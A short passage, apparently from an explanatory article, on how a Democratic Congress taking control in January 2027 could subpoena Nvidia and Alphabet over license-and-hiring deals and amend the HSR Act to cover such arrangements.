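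Congress could settle the filing question more firmly than either agency. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, putting Warren, Blumenthal and Ron Wyden in the majority. Senate committees could then subpoena information that Warren and Blumenthal could only request from Huang, including how many people Nvidia hired and why it chose a license. The committees could ask Alphabet the same questions.

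Congress could also amend the HSR Act to cover a license combined with the hiring of a startup's leaders. That would remove the doubt about the FTC's power to write such a rule, but lawmakers would still have to decide how to count the new hires' pay and how to exempt ordinary recruiting.
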